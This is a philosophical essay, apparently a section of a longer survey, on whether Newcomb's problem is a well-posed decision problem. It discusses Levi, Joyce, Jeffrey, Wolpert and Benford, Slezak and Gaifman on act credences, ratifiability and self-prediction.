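In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), the causal decision theorist James Joyce defends act credences against Levi. He argues that free agency, rather than causal theory, requires agents to have them. To see herself as free to do something, a person must believe that deciding to do it will cause her to do it. She also can't reach a decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding. Those beliefs are self-fulfilling, because becoming convinced that she has decided to act is what makes it true.

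Joyce nevertheless agreed with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. He called act probabilities "a kind of epiphenomena in decision theory," much as Levi did five years later. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) conclude that he and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, so for him deliberating involves predicting, whereas Levi keeps "prediction" for beliefs that rest on ordinary evidence. Both think that a deliberating agent may set aside such evidence about what she is likely to do.

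Liu and Price also trace the thesis to a limit in Frank Ramsey's 1926 method of measuring credence. Ramsey inferred a person's credences from the gambles she accepts. A gamble on whether she will accept another gamble just adds a prize for accepting it, so her response reveals only what she wants, not what she expects. One could trivially extend the method by giving her a phone that predicts her actions from her past behavior and counting the phone as part of her. "She" would then have credences about her own acts. So whether the thesis is true depends partly on what we count as an agent and a credence.

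This fits Joyce's 2002 paper well, but Hájek less well. Hájek's diner predicts his own order from ordinary evidence and sees no reason to stop predicting when he starts to choose from the menu.

### Causal theories that rely on act credences

The verbal diagnosis also fails for a later version of causal theory in Joyce's lecture slides, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009). Joyce was responding to Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case. You are deciding whether to shoot King Alfred, whose death would bring about a golden age. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but also makes them miss, and Alfred tortures anyone who misses. Thirty percent of people in your position have the lesion. Seventy percent of those with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Killing Alfred is worth 10 to you, missing is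 worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0.

If you are 30% confident that you have the lesion, shooting has a causal value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it looks better than not shooting. But 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion. Once you notice that you are inclined to shoot, you should become more confident that you have it, and shooting looks worse. Egan concluded that causal theory wrongly implies that you should shoot. Joyce replied that you shouldn't act on the first calculation, because it leaves out relevant evidence about what you are likely to do. In his account, which follows a model by Brian Skyrms, you revise your credences about what you will do and recalculate until nothing changes. You end up 50% confident that you have the lesion, with both options worth 0, and you may rationally choose either.

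Your final credence that you will shoot depends on which conditional probability you hold fixed. If you hold fixed the probability of the lesion given that you shoot, which corresponds to backward reliability, you end up 60% confident that you will shoot. If you hold fixed the probability of shooting given the lesion, which corresponds to forward reliability, you end up 40% confident. Joyce preferred the second method but said he had no principled argument against the first.

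Joyce and Levi really do disagree here. Your credence about your own act changes your credence about the lesion, which changes the expected value of shooting. Levi said that act credences must never be used to determine expected values. If he is right, Joyce's procedure is illegitimate. Joyce cannot drop the act credences either. Hájek notes that a causal theorist needs them whenever she thinks her acts are correlated with the states that matter. Without them she has no credence about the lesion, so shooting has no causal value to compare with 0.

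Levi's objection would also rule out an attempt to reconcile the two theories. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains a model by Huttegger in which an evidential theorist keeps revising her credences about what she will do as she deliberates. As she learns more about her own beliefs and desires, her choice gradually stops being evidence about the prediction, and she ends up taking both boxes. Khan proves that this result doesn't depend on exactly how the evidence weakens in Newcomb's problem, but that the outcome does depend on this in Death in Damascus, where the two theories may still disagree.

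Joyce himself says that information about act probabilities is irrelevant in Newcomb cases, so a causal theorist can take both boxes without using it.

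## Later arguments that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem

Other writers have also argued that the problem itself is flawed, mostly without using Levi's work. David Wolpert of NASA and the physicist Gregory Benford come closest to Levi's first claim, because they too think the story leaves something out. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take one box himself because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

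### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the usual story mixes up two different games. Let C be the player's choice and F the being's forecast. There are two ways to write the probability of a particular choice and forecast together:

P(C, F) = P(C) × P(F | C)

P(C, F) = P(F) × P(C | F)

In their view, one-boxers use the first formula, in which the being's skill fixes P(F | C) and the player controls only P(C), so she does best by taking one box. Two-boxers use the second, in which the being controls P(F) and the player chooses freely regardless of the forecast. P(C | F) is then the same for every forecast, and she does best by taking both boxes.

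Wolpert and Benford prove that the player and the being can't both have these powers. Suppose the player takes both boxes three times out of four, whatever the forecast. Her choice is then independent of the forecast. The being is right about one-boxers as often as it forecasts one-boxing, and right about two-boxers as often as it forecasts two-boxing. These two success rates add up to 100%, so they can't both be above 50%, let alone 90%. The powers are compatible only if the player is certain to choose one particular way. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the question "is not properly posed" until someone specifies which game it describes, and that it then has a single correct answer.

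The proof is right, but two-boxers don't have to accept the second game. You can write any joint distribution in both ways, so the formulas alone can't conflict. The conflict comes from the extra assumption that the choice is statistically independent of the forecast. Suppose that half of all people are one-boxers by temperament, that everyone acts on their temperament 90% of the time, and that the being gives each person a personality test that reveals it perfectly. A hundred people might then divide like this:

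| | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Being forecast one-boxing | 45 | 5 |
| Being forecast two-boxing | 5 | 45 |

Temperament causes both the choice and the forecast, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree on every number in the table and on what causes what, and still disagree about what to do, so saying more about the causes doesn't settle the dispute.

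The two-boxer relies on information that isn't in the table. *Coherent Care*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, says that causal decision theory needs "some sort of counterfactual structure" in addition to probabilities and utilities, while evidential decision theory needs only those two. The two-boxer gets the main fact she needs from Nozick's story, in which the being filled the boxes before she chose.

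Wolpert and Benford say their analysis would be the same if the being made its "forecast" after the choice, or simply watched. But the order matters to a causal theorist. If the being watches you choose and then fills the box, taking one box causes the million to be there, so you should take one. Wolpert and Benford's analysis doesn't distinguish these cases, so it leaves out what two-boxers care about, which is whether the choice affects what is in the box.

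The proof does count against a two-boxer who thinks both that she can make her choice independent of the forecast and that the being is 90% reliable about her whichever option she chooses. Someone who insists that her choice is free can easily slip into holding both beliefs.

Wolpert and Benford list Levi's note among earlier work without discussing it. They object that the problem leaves unspecified who controls which probabilities, whereas Levi objected that it omits a numerical probability. In a footnote, they let the player decide which game to play, in which case she should pick the second only if the being is more than 99.9% likely to have forecast one-boxing. They remark that the story doesn't give this probability, which is the one Levi had asked for.

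### Jeffrey's change of mind

Jeffrey had good reason to want to dismiss Newcomb's problem, since it was the main objection to his theory. At first he accepted it as a real decision problem and held that two-boxing was the right answer. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* he tried to reach that answer with a test he called ratifiability, which says to choose an option only if it would still look best once you were sure you were going to choose it. But the test failed in some cases. In *Chapter 4*, a later chapter on decision from his Princeton website, he denied that Newcomb problems are decision problems.

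One of his complaints, the reverse of Levi's, is that the story gives too much information. If it fixes both the forward and the backward reliability, it fixes how likely the chooser is to take each option, as Rabinowicz also found. But someone who is deciding has to end up nearly certain of taking one option, so the probability of her act must be able to change. It can change in an ordinary decision because we are told only how likely each outcome is given each act.

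This complaint applies only to versions that give both reliabilities and require them to hold throughout deliberation. Jeffrey's other argument goes further. He proposed that treating an act as a cause of a state means expecting the probability of the state, given the act, to stay the same as the act becomes more or less likely. He thought that this conditional probability doesn't stay the same in Newcomb problems.

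His example comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Suppose that among smokers with the bad form of the gene, 90% will go on smoking and 20% will get cancer. Among other smokers, the figures are 50% and 1%. A smoker thinks it 30% likely that she has the bad form. For her, the probability of cancer is 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits, so the evidential rule may tell her to quit. But if she found out which form she had, the probability would be either 20% or 1% whatever she did, and she would rather smoke.

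According to Jeffrey, Newcomb's problem works in a similar way. It is as if the chooser and the being each drew a ticket from the same urn, which holds "one" and "two" tickets in unknown proportions, and the tickets determined her choice and its prediction. If every mix seems equally likely to her, the probability that the being drew "one" is 2/3 if she draws "one" and 1/3 if she draws "two". As she becomes surer of what she will do, she also becomes surer of the mix, so her own draw is weaker evidence of the being's. When she is about 99.9% sure of taking both boxes, the difference between the two probabilities has fallen from 1/3 to 0.001. Beyond that point, even the evidential rule favors two-boxing. Jeffrey imagined that she might need a minute's deliberation to reach it.

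He concluded that Fisher's smoker isn't really deciding, because her genes have already set her odds of continuing to smoke at either 9 to 1 or 1 to 1, and she can only discover which. He compared Newcomb problems to the staircase in M. C. Escher's print, where each step looks fine but the whole is impossible.

Jeffrey doesn't cite Levi in the chapter. His conclusion is close to what Levi said in 2007, but he reaches it by tracking changes in the chooser's credence about her own act, and Levi thought she shouldn't have such a credence. The conclusion is also convenient for Jeffrey, who says that his 1965 measure of an act's value is adequate once we exclude Newcomb problems. A causal theorist can fairly complain that Jeffrey has saved his theory by disqualifying the counterexamples, unless he has some other reason to think that the chooser isn't deciding. He has one in the smoker's case,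 because people who resolve to quit often fail. But in the original problem, he admits that you can surely just reach out and take either one box or two.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, defends the problem against Jeffrey. As Joyce describes Jeffrey's worry, the chooser has so much evidence connecting her act with the state of the world that she can't see her choice as a cause of anything, and so can't see it as free. Joyce answers, much as he did in 2002, that the chooser's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her act. Making up her mind creates new evidence that can outweigh any statistics she started with. In this sense she is free to believe what she wants about her own act.

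If she does this, some of her other probabilities have to change. Suppose she becomes 99% sure that she will take both boxes and still thinks the being is 90% reliable about people who make either choice. Then, if it predicted that she would take one box, there is only about an 8% chance that she will. That seems acceptable, because the 90% figure for one-box predictions was about people in general, and she now knows more about herself. It is also awkward for Jeffrey, because she keeps the probability of the prediction given each choice fixed while the probability of her choice changes, which is how he says an ordinary decision works. His old rule then applies, and under it she should take one box. So Joyce can keep Newcomb's problem as a counterexample.

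### Can you choose if someone has predicted you?

In late 2025, Nina Panickssery raised a similar worry about freedom on LessWrong. She argued that if a being can predict you perfectly, or even just better than chance, you have no real choice, so asking how many boxes to take is like asking what a finished circuit board should output. *Does dissolving Newcomb's paradox matter?*, a reply posted in December, accepted that you have no real choice once you face the boxes. But it argued that you can still choose what kind of agent to be before the being turns up, and that this makes the problem interesting.

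I don't think the reply needed to concede so much. Friends often predict each other's choices better than chance, and nobody concludes that they never choose anything. Hieronymi gives a more extreme example, in which a woman pays neuroscientists, who have put a chip in her brain, to make sure that she decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, though she is still confident that they will get her to change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk." Hieronymi says that she has made a decision, even though she was sure beforehand what it would be. Some people will feel that the scientists made it for her, but Newcomb's being does much less than they do, since it only makes a forecast.

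Choosing what kind of agent to be is also a different problem from choosing how many boxes to take. If you can make yourself a one-boxer before the being examines you, causal decision theory recommends doing so, because it will cause the being to put the million in the box. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree only about what to do once the boxes have been filled.

Levi's thesis doesn't help Panickssery either, because it doesn't rule out predictions by anyone else.

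### Is the story incoherent?

Maitzen and Wilson's *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* makes a stronger objection than Levi's. The probability that Levi says is missing can be added to the problem's description, but Maitzen and Wilson think that no finite description could be complete, and that nobody therefore understands the problem.

They begin with someone who sees the two boxes but knows nothing about a prediction. She should obviously take both, so this isn't yet Newcomb's problem. To face the problem, she has to believe that the being predicted how many boxes she would take, which raises the question of the circumstances in which she would take them. These can't be circumstances in which she knows nothing about a prediction, so they have to be ones in which she believes that the being predicted how many boxes she would take. The same question then arises about that phrase, and so on without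 end, so the description can never be completed.

The obvious answer is "in these circumstances", which Maitzen and Wilson reject because it doesn't say what the circumstances are. But we often understand descriptions like this. For example, a pollster can predict how people will vote in an election in which all the voters know about the poll. Understanding this doesn't require an infinitely long sentence, and it would still make sense if the pollster gave out prizes according to the prediction.

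They also give a version with probabilities. The probability of the million given one-boxing is a ratio, so it exists only if the chooser gives one-boxing a probability above zero. If she is rational, she will do that only if she already accepts that one-boxing makes the million likely, and she can accept that only if the conditional probability exists. This shows that the two beliefs depend on each other, but not that she can't have both. She might also start with some credence in one-boxing because she hasn't yet worked out what is rational, as Hájek's point about timing suggests. And not everyone defines conditional probability as a ratio. Jeffrey says in a note that his smoker's probability of cancer given the bad gene is 20% even if the probability of the bad gene is zero.

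Maitzen and Wilson don't cite Levi, but the Australian philosopher Peter Slezak does. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), Slezak rejects Levi's view that the problem is underspecified and says that it is perfectly clear and paradoxical. He also thinks that Maitzen and Wilson's regress is a symptom of a circularity that we can understand very well.

Slezak starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if neither does. If the other prisoner is your exact double, the payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem. Slezak says the demon in Newcomb's problem works like a mirror, so you are playing against yourself. He puts the paradox in two statements: I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts, and the demon predicts whatever I choose. It follows that I choose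 the opposite of whatever I choose, which resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is false".

The first statement is flawed because the chooser wants money, and nothing in the story implies that she is trying to do the opposite of what the demon predicts. She can, without contradiction, take both boxes as the demon predicted and get $1,000, or take one as it predicted and get the million. A two-boxer may hope that the demon expected her to take one box, which is unlikely but not contradictory. And in Slezak's own version of the story, the demon is right only 95% of the time, so it sometimes fails to predict her choice.

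Slezak describes how to stage the problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on a person's scalp can pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before she is aware of deciding to act, and a computer could use that signal to fill the box or leave it empty. The signal might not reveal which choice she is about to make. But if it did, people could play the game and collect their winnings, and it would be hard to keep calling the problem incoherent.

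Slezak saw that Levi's slogan about deliberation and prediction was related to his own diagnosis, but remarked that Levi didn't seem to use it to explain Newcomb's problem. Levi used it for that purpose two years later.

### Gaifman's ban on circular reasons

The argument closest to Levi's second claim came from Haim Gaifman, his colleague at Columbia. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) thanks Levi for discussions and proposes that your reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option but not to your choosing it. Levi's and Spohn's bans follow from this general rule. Gaifman allows an exception when the point is to show somebody something, as when you meet a friend at the airport so that she will know you came.

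One of his examples shows what can go wrong without the rule. Clive asks Eve for a loan. Cassandra, who is known for good predictions, warns Eve that he probably won't repay it, but predicts that Eve will lend anyway. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 and her own 0.2. On Gaifman's figures, lending then has an expected value of about −0.9, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra's second prediction wrong, and Eve would trust her less. If Eve lowered the weight of Cassandra's opinion to 0.7, lending would have an expected value of about +0.4, so she should lend. But lending would prove Cassandra right, so Eve should refuse after all. Gaifman's solution is that Eve can't base her choice on a forecast of that choice. She should ignore the second prediction, listen to the warning and keep her money.

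The rule also forbids estimating how likely you are to choose something, because such an estimate refers to your choosing it. Gaifman goes further and requires your choice to be probabilistically independent of anything it has no bearing on. Otherwise you can work out something about your choice indirectly. Suppose you are 50% confident that the million is in the box, but would be only 10% confident if you learned that you were taking both. Then you must be at least 40% confident that you will take one box.

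Hieronymi gives what looks like a counterexample to the rule. You believe that the neuroscientists are going to make you decide to take a walk, and you would rather not wait around, so you decide to go now. A forecast of your own decision is part of your reason for making it, yet no paradox results. Gaifman could say that you are treating the later decision as an outside event and only choosing when to go, but then the rule applies to fewer cases than it first seemed to.

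Gaifman ends up recommending one box, rather than concluding that Newcomb's problem is ill-posed or that one-boxers reason in a circle. The charge of circularity would follow if the choice had no bearing on what is in the box. But he imagines someone who has played many times and watched others play, and has nearly always seen the million go to people who took one box. He thinks she can't honestly say that her choice has no bearing on what she will find, even if she has no idea how it could. He predicts that if people could play repeatedly for $10,000 and $10,010, he would soon switch to one-boxing, and he suspects that David Lewis would too.

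Lewis held that one should take both boxes however good the predictor is. Gaifman's rule can't show that he is wrong, because it applies only after we have decided what our choice has a bearing on, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about that.
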